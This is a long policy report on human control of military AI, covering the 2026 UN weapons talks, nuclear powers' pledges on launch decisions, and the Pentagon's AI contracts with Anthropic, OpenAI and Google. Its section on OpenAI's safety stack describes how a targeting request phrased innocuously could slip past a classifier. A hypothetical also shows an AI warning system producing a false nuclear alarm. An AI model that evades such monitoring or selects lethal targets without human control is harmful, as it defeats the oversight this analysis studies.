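Far fewer states signed the 2026 declaration than the earlier ones. It went little further than they did, so its wording alone probably doesn't explain the drop. The United States had sponsored or joined all three earlier texts. China signed only the first, which was the vaguest.

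### The UN text of September 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A new protocol would bind the states that accepted it. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. In 2023 they told a group of governmental experts to draft the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This allowed supporters and opponents of a treaty to work on the same text.

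The group adopted its final report on September 4, 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the group's agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

The munition appears to meet this definition. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained for the record on the last day how delegations should read it. A particular formation counts as a specific group of targets if military personnel have picked it out, but a system still counts as autonomous if they give it only a class of targets and it decides which objects to hit. The chair also stressed that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A manufacturer therefore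 could not avoid the definition by insisting that it built its munition to destroy equipment, if the munition can also kill the crew.

The definition may reach well beyond single weapons. In the EJIL: Talk! analysis, Aurel Sari points out that earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", while the final text requires only that they operate together. An unarmed drone that locates the radar and passes its position to the munition could count as part of the weapon system under the UN text, whereas the American directive excludes unarmed platforms. Sari notes that the new wording could extend legal reviews to equipment that isn't a weapon, and that it's unclear whether states intended this.

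Weapons that meet the definition are not banned, but they are subject to the report's central requirement of "control and human judgment". The wording in the March draft was "context appropriate human judgment and control" (Al-Monitor, 2026). The new word order matters because "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". For example, a timer that makes the munition destroy itself after two hours is a form of control, even though no person is exercising it.

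Israel welcomed the change. Its delegate said the old phrase could easily be read as requiring ongoing human control, when people might exercise judgment through a system's design, its limits and the decision to activate it. Greece preferred the old word order but accepted the new one because it thought the rest of the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the word "human" attached to both nouns. Before the group adopted the report, Türkiye put on record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. Governments could therefore join the consensus while disagreeing about what the phrase required.

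Delegations also debated a phrase that would have required people to stay able to act on their judgment for as long as the system was operating. On a natural reading, the officer would then need a radio link to the munition or some other way to intervene. Singapore objected that the phrase implied constant human control and contradicted the idea of autonomy. Türkiye's statement suggests that at least some governments joined the consensus on the understanding that no such duty existed.

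The draft included practical measures, such as limits on the kinds of target and on the area and duration of an operation. The ICRC told delegates that these measures set no maximum, and that some required only that a user be able to impose a limit, not that she actually impose one. The two-hour search would meet these measures, and nothing in the ICRC's description suggests that a twenty-hour search would automatically fail them. Canada argued that the measures should depend on context and need not all apply.

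Negotiators removed some safeguards in the final hours. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that the United States and Russia forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. If that clause applied to every target, it would have come closer than anything else in the text to putting a human in the loop, and the munition could not have attacked without someone checking the radar first. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same report, adds that negotiators also removed a reference to ethics and requirements for systems to work predictably and reliably. Only weeks earlier, the ICRC had asked states to keep predictability and reliability in the text because it considered them essential to meaningful human control.

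### What the November conference decided

The convention's members could have opened treaty negotiations at their November review conference in Geneva, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they did not. They gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

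Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the changes to the text over the last two days. He favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates told him, but his account shows how the consensus rule works. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Supporters first changed this to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions", with a presumption that it would become a protocol, and then dropped the presumption. By two in the morning on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

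The majority made these concessions because otherwise they would have left with nothing. A state content with existing law loses little if talks collapse, so it can hold out longer than a state that wants a new rule. The conference's Swiss president called the outcome a "significant step forward", and the expert group now has a mandate to produce an instrument. But that instrument will also need consensus, so Russia or the United States could block any rule that would prohibit the use of the munition.

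Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules must look elsewhere. The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, and in December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to three. Willing states could also write their own treaty, as some did for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. Such a treaty could require a radio link, or human approval of every target, because objectors would have no veto. But it would bind only the states that joined, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined the mine ban.

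## What have the nuclear powers promised about human control?

The United States, Britain, France and China have all promised that people will control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which goes further than their promises about conventional weapons. They have promised much less about the computers that would warn a president of an attack under way. Russia has joined none of these promises.

### The steps around a launch decision

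The decision to launch is one step in a chain. In the United States, satellites detect the heat of rocket engines and radars track rising objects. Computers combine the signals, and officers judge whether they show an attack. Advisers then brief the president on strike options that planners prepared in advance. The president alone decides, and proves their identity with a code. A command centre sends an encrypted order, which the missile and submarine crews check before they carry it out. A missile fired from a nearby submarine could arrive within about fifteen minutes, so the president might have only a few minutes to choose.

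Engineers could add AI at any of these steps. Anthony Cotton, then the general in command of American nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. A promise that covered only the decision itself would allow every use he had in mind, but it would also allow a system that shaped the decision so heavily that the president had little left to decide.

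### From "informing and executing" to "the decision"

The broadest American promise is in the Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's October 2022 statement of nuclear policy. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers warning, analysis and targeting advice, and "executing" covers the order and the crews who carry it out. The promise applies only to "critical" actions, and the review does not define that word. A program that discards sensor readings as noise might be critical, because a mistake could hide an attack or create a false alarm, but an official could call it routine data processing.

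The United States, Britain and France had made almost the same promise that summer, in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their wording, "human control and involvement" for the same critical actions, is slightly looser, because a human can be involved without approving anything. Britain also made its own promise in June 2022, to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it uses AI in its strategic systems. That promise covers who is in charge, but not how the prime minister learns that missiles are coming.

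Other governments were harder to persuade. The United States included the joint paper's wording in the first version of its Political Declaration on military AI but removed it from the revised version. In September 2024, the wording reappeared in the Seoul Blueprint for Action, which China did not join.

Two months later, China accepted a narrower statement. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. The statement omits the words "informing and executing", so either country could hand its warning and analysis to AI without contradicting it. It also affirms only that human control is needed, which is a little weaker than a promise to maintain it.

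Congress passed its own provision the following month, in the defence act for fiscal 2025. The act makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It mentions the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". It is the only one of these texts that specifically names communications, which matters because a fake or garbled launch order is a real danger. However, it does not mention warning systems.

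Although this is in a statute, it is only a statement of policy worded with "should", and it sets no penalty and cuts off no money. A tougher 2023 bill from Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have barred federal spending on any autonomous system that launches a nuclear weapon, or selects targets for one, without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. The nuclear ban in the Senate committee's 2026 draft is narrower than that bill's because it doesn't cover the choice of targets.

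A UN General Assembly resolution in late 2025 asked nuclear-armed states to keep human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems that use AI, and to publish policies to that effect. In the committee vote that November, 115 states supported it, 8 opposed it and 44 abstained. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, and China did not vote in favour. Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding. Three of the opponents had promised much the same in 2022, so the vote doesn't show that the opponents reject human control.

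| Text | Warning, analysis and targeting advice | Decision to use | Orders and launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | Human in the loop, if "critical" | Covered, including the decision to stop | Human in the loop, if "critical" |
| US–UK–French paper, 2022, and Seoul Blueprint, 2024 | Human control and involvement, if "critical" | Covered | Human control and involvement, if "critical" |
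| British promise, 2022 | Not mentioned | Covered by "political control" | Arguably covered by "political control" |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Not mentioned | Covered | Not mentioned |
| US defence act, fiscal 2025 | Not mentioned | Assumes that the president decides | Covered, as policy |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Covered where it is part of the command system | Covered | Covered |

### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

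Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, quotes him describing it in more than one way. He first gave the broadest version, that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI, short for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI). In the same sentence, he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later he said that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

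Those phrases describe very different promises. Suppose an army sends out a thousand loitering munitions over a week, each of which finds and attacks a radar by itself. A person has to be involved in each of the thousand attacks if the understanding covers "any military decisions", but one general's order on the first morning is enough if it covers only the launch of a "major military operation".

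Taken literally, the broad version would also apply to a program that reorders spare parts and to the self-firing warship guns that Directive 3000.09 allows. The United States would have to change its rules to comply, and nothing suggests that it plans to. The narrow version would require little change from anyone, since neither country is known to let software start wars. The narrow version also leaves unclear what counts as major. An invasion counts and a strike on one radar probably doesn't, but a cyberattack that shuts down a city's electricity might.

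Every version requires only that a human be "involved", which is weaker than the "control" in the Biden–Xi statement. In Bessent's first version, the AI makes the decision and a human takes part in some unstated way.

A nuclear launch is a major military action on any reading, so the understanding covers it. But the understanding adds nothing to what Biden and Xi had already affirmed about the decision to launch. If it adds anything, it is for conventional weapons, where the wording is least clear.

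China has described the meeting differently. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions or nuclear weapons. It presents the remark as Xi's own view rather than a joint commitment, though it does record an agreement on an action plan for relations between the two countries. According to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026), Xi had told Trump much the same at the White House in September.

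The American and Chinese governments can publish matching statements when they want to. After the September summit, each announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans wrote "SI" where the Chinese wrote "AI". The two governments do not seem to have published a similar pair of texts for the military understanding.

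China also didn't confirm an earlier American account of an agreement. After the two presidents met in May, a White House fact sheet claimed they had agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and that North Korea should give up its own. Chinese statements affirmed neither point, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. Bessent didn't necessarily invent the understanding, since Xi may well have agreed to a statement that his officials saw no reason to publish. But if China later let AI start an operation, the United States could cite only its own Treasury Secretary's interview as evidence of the understanding.

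According to Reuters' paraphrase, Bessent also mentioned "other safeguards" but didn't list them. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. The arrangement Bessent described doesn't include Russia, although the Chinese Foreign Ministry had announced in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026* (2026) that all three presidents would meet in Shenzhen to discuss strategic stability. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, where they could put something in writing.

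### A false warning

Suppose that an AI system at an American warning centre combines satellite and radar data and wrongly reports, with 97 percent confidence, that sixty missiles are heading for the United States. The system has misread sunlight on high cloud, then interpreted some ambiguous radar returns to fit. The officers on duty have two minutes to assess the report. They see the system's conclusion but not the raw signals, and the system has been right for years, so they confirm the report. A second program ranks an attack on the other country's missile silos first among the strike options. The president picks that option and gives the code, and the crews launch.

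The United States would have kept its side of the Biden–Xi statement, because a human controlled the decision. It would have kept the Trump–Xi understanding under either reading of its scope, because humans were involved throughout. It would probably have complied with the defence act too, because the order was genuine, the crews took positive human actions, and the act does not mention warning. The act's examples suggest that a faulty warning system would not count as compromising "the integrity of nuclear safeguards", though one could argue that it does.

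Only the 2022 promises give much basis for objecting, and even they may not have been broken. The warning was surely critical to informing the president, but if the officers had to confirm it before it went further, there was a human in the loop. The joint paper's wording is harder to satisfy, because the officers were involved but hardly controlled an analysis they couldn't check. If the system had sent its warning straight to the president, the United States would have broken both promises.

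People have caught false warnings, usually because they had other evidence. In November 1979, computers at the American warning headquarters showed a large Soviet attack, but the data came from a training exercise. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five.

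The United States has long sought confirmation from two kinds of sensor, normally satellites and radar. In the example, the two agreed only because one program had interpreted both. A more useful promise would be that people can compare the satellite and radar evidence without relying on one AI to interpret both. The House bill on autonomous weapons would require a similar check on AI-generated targets.

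A phone call might also help a president learn that the missiles weren't real, if he could reach Beijing within two minutes and believed the answer. In September the American and Chinese governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

### Do such statements matter if nobody can check them?

No outsider can inspect the software in another country's nuclear command system, and none of these statements provides for inspections. Supporters think the statements are still worth having. A public promise gives officials inside each government something to cite when a contractor or a general proposes more automation. It also reassures rivals. If Chinese planners feared that an American machine might launch missiles by itself, they would have more reason to put their own missiles on alert, and American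 planners would react the same way to a Chinese machine.

The automatic launch that these pledges rule out has a partial precedent. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for passing on launch orders if an attack destroyed the leadership. By most accounts it left the last step to officers in a bunker, but it came closer to automatic launch than anything the United States is known to have built.

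Statements can also lead to firmer commitments. In 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", which nobody could verify either. Two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles and allowed inspectors to check. The declaration probably didn't cause the treaty, but it recorded that both men wanted to move in that direction.

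Sceptics can point to 1998, when Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed not to aim their countries' nuclear missiles at each other. The agreement did little to limit either country in a crisis, because crews could have restored the old targets within minutes and neither side could tell whether the other had changed anything. On this view, the Biden–Xi statement was an even smaller concession, because the two leaders agreed to keep a power that neither wanted to give up.

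A president's promise to keep the launch decision seems believable even without inspection, because presidents have strong reasons of their own to keep it. But commanders want AI in warning and analysis for its speed, and keeping people properly involved would sacrifice some of that speed. A promise covering warning and analysis would therefore change the most, but it would also deserve the least trust if it were unverified. The Biden–Xi statement does not cover either use.

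The Shenzhen understanding has a more basic weakness, because a statement can reassure a rival or help an official win an argument only if people know what it says. Chinese officers can quote the 2024 sentence to their superiors because their own government published it, but they can't do that with an American minister's remarks on CNBC.

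## What do AI companies' military contracts forbid?

Neither side can change a contract alone, but the AI contracts the Pentagon signed in 2026 seem to add little to what the law and the department's own policy already forbid. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had terms that ruled out two uses altogether. When the company refused to drop those terms, the Pentagon blacklisted it.

### The demand for "all lawful purposes"

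American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave the military a looser usage policy than it gave ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But the policy always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Department of Defense worked under those terms, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

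That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept an all-lawful-purposes clause, which lets the government use an AI system for anything the law permits. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put this clause in all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

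Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had a different reason for each ban. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. This objection could lapse as models improve. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency can buy location records for millions of phones, and a model could use them to compile a file on everyone who attended a protest. Warren (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth that the department regularly acquires large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data, and that no law prohibits it from using lethal autonomous weapons in war.

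Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that work "without human involvement", according to the radio station WFMD. His statement about weapons is weaker than Anthropic's ban, because an officer who launches a weapon is involved even if the weapon then picks its own targets.

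The two sides also disagreed about who should have the power to say no. Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that the department had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, later alleged that Anthropic said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its bans. A commander under attack could hardly wait for that call. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

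### The blacklisting and the courts

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats treated Claude as both a danger to the military and essential to it. After Amodei refused the day before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred all military contractors from doing any business with the company. The government then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

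In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had not given it a fair hearing beforehand. The law they used concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that description. Government lawyers argued that AI models are too huge and opaque for the department to evaluate as it would hardware, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models.

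The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, handled the designation under a 2018 supply-chain law and was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military supply during a war. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, after the ruling contractors could not use Claude in Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and other government agencies could keep using it.

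On September 25 the same court upheld the designation 2–1. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk. The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks government users wanted done. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company favoured AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had hostile states in mind, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

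The courts emphasised different ways of limiting a model. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the military usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it. The D.C. Circuit's majority gave more weight to built-in refusals. A company can train a model to refuse certain requests, and the model will keep refusing them without further action from the company.

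Neither decision requires the Pentagon to accept a limit on autonomous weapons. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI vendor, so Anthropic could win on every point and still sell nothing to the military. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, according to Michael in September, about 90 percent of the department's classified AI work had already left Anthropic and the rest would follow by the end of the month.

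### OpenAI's clause, phrase by phrase

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon on February 27, within hours of the president's order. The published clause starts by letting the Pentagon use OpenAI's AI for "all lawful purposes", the term that Anthropic had refused. Most of the apparent limits in the rest of the clause narrow that permission very little.

| Phrase | Effect |
|---|---|
| "consistent with applicable law" | Repeats "lawful" |
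| "operational requirements" | Refers to the department's own needs |
| "well-established safety and oversight protocols" | Names no protocol, and the department could probably write its own |
| "independently direct" | Leaves out weapons that a person helps to direct, and perhaps software that only recommends targets |
| "autonomous weapons" | Has no definition in the published text, though the department's directive has one |
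| "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Limits the ban to cases that another rule already covers |
| "other high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker" | Applies the same kind of condition to decisions outside weapons |
| "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" | Concerns whether a system works as intended, not whether anyone approves its actions |

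Suppose the army flies a hundred armed drones over a battlefield. An AI model in a distant data centre analyses their video, identifies enemy vehicles and assigns each drone a target. An officer started the operation, but nobody approves each attack. Anthropic's terms would have forbidden the army to use Claude for this. OpenAI's clause forbids it only if a law, regulation or policy requires human control of the drones.

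Such a rule is hard to find. Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials approve a weapon that chooses its own targets. Once they had approved it, the army could use the model whether or not the "human judgment" in the directive amounts to "control". If it does, the officer's decision to start the operation might be all the control that the directive requires, and the model would arguably not be directing the drones "independently".

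The clause gives OpenAI a remedy if the Department breaks its own rules, but it doesn't add any new ones. For example, a commander's rules of engagement could require a person to approve every strike. If the army let the model skip that step, it would be breaking its orders. Those rules might also count as Department policy, in which case the army would be breaking its contract too, and OpenAI could terminate the agreement.

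OpenAI and the department strengthened the surveillance terms on March 2, three days after the deal. Under the new text, the AI "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, including through personal data that the department buys. OpenAI also reported an assurance that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for information about Americans that an agency picks up while looking for someone else. Unlike the weapons ban, the surveillance ban applies even if no other rule requires it. OpenAI announced no similar change to the weapons clause.

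### Would the clause change with the policy?

OpenAI maintains that later changes in law or policy would not loosen the contract. Howard and Versweyveld argue in five steps that they would:

1. The contract's limits depend on outside rules. The department may do whatever is lawful, and the weapons ban applies only where a rule requires human control.
2. A contract that refers to the law normally means the law at the time the parties act, not the law when they signed. In 1871 a railway gave a couple free lifetime passes to settle their injury claims. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that the railway no longer had to honour them.
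3. A government can't bargain away its power to make new law. In a 1996 case, savings banks had contracts that required them to comply with "all applicable statutes", and the Supreme Court treated this as including later statutes.
4. Parties who want to fix the law at the date of signing can write a "freezing clause". OpenAI's published text has none, and the experts whom Howard and Versweyveld consulted knew of none in American government procurement. A court might not enforce one against the government anyway.
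5. The sentence about Directive 3000.09 mentions the 2023 version but only describes what it requires. It does not make that version a term of the contract.

The court cases support this argument less than they seem to. In both, Congress passed a stricter law that overrode an older promise, whereas OpenAI's critics fear that the department will loosen its policy. A looser policy wouldn't make it illegal to honour a stricter contract, and the department had worked under Anthropic's stricter terms for months. In the savings-bank case, the Court also held the government liable for breaking its promise, so a company with a firm enough contract might at least win damages.

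The wording better supports Howard and Versweyveld. The clause refers to whatever "Department policy requires", without a date. The next sentence dates the directive, so the drafters knew how to specify a version of a rule. That sentence is about testing, so it seems a weak basis for freezing every rule on human control at that date, though a lawyer for OpenAI could argue that the date shows which policy both sides had in mind.

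Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, wrote that the company "intended" the contract to refer to the law as it stood at signing. That would help OpenAI more if the department had shared this intention, but nothing public shows that it did. Other lawyers have sided with the critics. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, for example, argued that the contract obliges the department to follow only the law and its own policy, which it can change at any time.

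Even if OpenAI is right that the clause freezes the directive's current rules, the clause would not require a human in the loop. It would keep the senior review and testing rules in force if a future policy dropped them, but it would still allow the hundred drones.

### OpenAI's other safeguards

In addition to the clause, OpenAI argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would need a model on board, and it provides its models only through the cloud. That is an obstacle for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio, but less of one for the hundred drones, because their model runs in a data centre and sends them instructions. OpenAI hasn't published the wording of the cloud-only term, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers weapons that connect to the cloud.

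OpenAI also says that it keeps full control of its "safety stack", the software around a model that can detect and block forbidden requests. This includes running and updating classifiers, programs that sort requests and answers by type. In principle, this gives OpenAI a way to notice a breach, which Anthropic lacked with its military models. A classifier could flag a request to choose a drone's next target, but it would have more trouble if the army asked only for "the most valuable vehicle in this image" and another program used the answer to direct an attack.

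The president's June memorandum, NSPM-11, may limit OpenAI's control of these safeguards. According to Constantin, it requires vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. If OpenAI tightened a classifier to block more targeting requests, the Pentagon might call that degrading the model, and OpenAI might answer that the classifier is separate from the model. How that disagreement is resolved could determine whether OpenAI can respond to misuse it discovers after the military has come to rely on the system.

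OpenAI also promises that cleared engineers and safety researchers will be "in the loop", but it has published nothing that gives them the power to approve or stop an operation. They may only see how the military uses the models and help to improve them. That could make misuse easier to detect, but it wouldn't put a human in the loop in the strict sense.

Anthropic had a clear ban but no way to see whether the military obeyed it. OpenAI may be able to see more, but its weapons ban is so conditional that employees who watched the drones operate might find no breach to report.

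### Google and xAI

Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", a day after more than 580 employees urged it to refuse. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* quotes a clause on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, under which Gemini "is not intended for, and should not be used for" either "without appropriate human oversight and control".

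Unlike OpenAI's, the clause specifically includes target selection. It would apply both to the model that picks vehicles for the hundred drones and to headquarters software that lists buildings for an officer to approve. It also doesn't depend on another rule requiring human control.

But the clause is weaker as a promise. "Not intended for" describes Google's purpose and places no duty on the military. "Should not" usually reads as advice, whereas a firm contract would use "shall not". The clause also doesn't define "appropriate", so the Pentagon could argue that the officer who launched the drones supplied enough oversight. Read literally, the clause would allow even mass surveillance with appropriate oversight.

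According to press reports, the agreement also gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions. The government can ask Google to adjust its safety settings and filters, and The Next Web notes that Google can't see how the military uses Gemini on networks cut off from the internet. So if the military used Gemini to choose targets without any human check, Google probably wouldn't find out, couldn't block the operation and would struggle to show that anyone had broken the contract.

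Google has kept some control over what it builds. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice commands for swarms of autonomous drones. Google cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review. A company can enforce its own refusal to build a product more easily than a clause about how a customer will use one, though the military can find another supplier.

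Even less is known about the terms of the deal for classified systems that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reached in February. xAI is now part of SpaceX. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle that allow "lawful operational use". Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements, and whether any company had received terms that the department refused to offer Anthropic. She set a deadline of July 20, but the department does not appear to have published the contracts.

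### What the released contracts show

In September 2026, the news site The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents it had obtained through a lawsuit. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, most of the documents concern prototype deals that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to refine their models for areas including intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". They also agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, forecast risks and join its simulated exercises, and in return could receive briefings on military missions and threats.

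Anthropic had agreed to help with autonomous systems well before it refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the companies' supposed limits. The two positions may be consistent, since "autonomous systems" could include a supply truck or a program that defends a network. But the phrase could also include weapons, and the government redacted too much for readers to tell which uses the parties meant.

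An amendment dated February 27 extends OpenAI's contract to classified networks. It provides for OpenAI engineers to help government staff install and use the system, and lets the company send those engineers to combat commands. This supports OpenAI's claim that its people will be present, but the amendment describes them as technical help, not supervisors. The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section, which might set out what they can check or stop.

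The released papers on Google and xAI have no oversight section, but the companies' classified agreements may have one. The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release equivalent documents for those companies.

The most disputed document is P00003, an earlier amendment to OpenAI's contract. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that the amendment required OpenAI to test and refine models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an amendment numbered P00003. If the phrase was in the final contract, OpenAI had promised to weaken one of the safeguards it later advertised.

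OpenAI says the document was a draft, and that OpenAI rejected the phrase and the department removed it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the release was labeled a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

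OpenAI's account is plausible, since a draft and a final text could have the same number and agencies do release the wrong documents. But the government promised to supply the correct document without saying when, so outsiders have had to rely on both parties' statements. The February 27 amendment has a section with the same heading, though the government redacted its text.

An OpenAI spokesman also told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects the company's ban on using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Neither his statement nor the company's own list of red lines includes the condition about law, regulation and policy.

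The public evidence varies a great deal between companies:

| Company | Published or officially released | Only reported or disputed | Still secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The two bans, as a court described them; parts of the 2025 contract | Whether exceptions required a call to the company | Redacted parts of the 2025 contract |
| OpenAI | The weapons and surveillance clauses; parts of the 2025 contract and its amendments | Whether "minimal refusal rates" was ever a final term | The oversight section; the exact cloud and safety-control terms |
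| Google | "Lawful operational use"; parts of the 2025 contract | The "not intended for" clause; adjustable safety settings; the lack of a veto | The full classified agreement |
| xAI | "Lawful operational use"; parts of the 2025 contract | Little about specific limits | The full classified agreement |
| NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | "Lawful operational use" | Little about specific limits | The full agreements |

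### Should companies set the limits?

The Pentagon's best argument against Anthropic's terms is that voters can remove a president who misuses autonomous weapons, but not a company's chief executive. The D.C. Circuit's majority similarly wrote that the president and the secretary of war must balance the competing risks, according to Stanciuc. A practical argument is that if eight suppliers each banned different things, officers would have to track which model they could use for which task. Even some critics of military AI dislike corporate limits. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that it was worrying to let private companies make decisions in warfare that are a state's responsibility.

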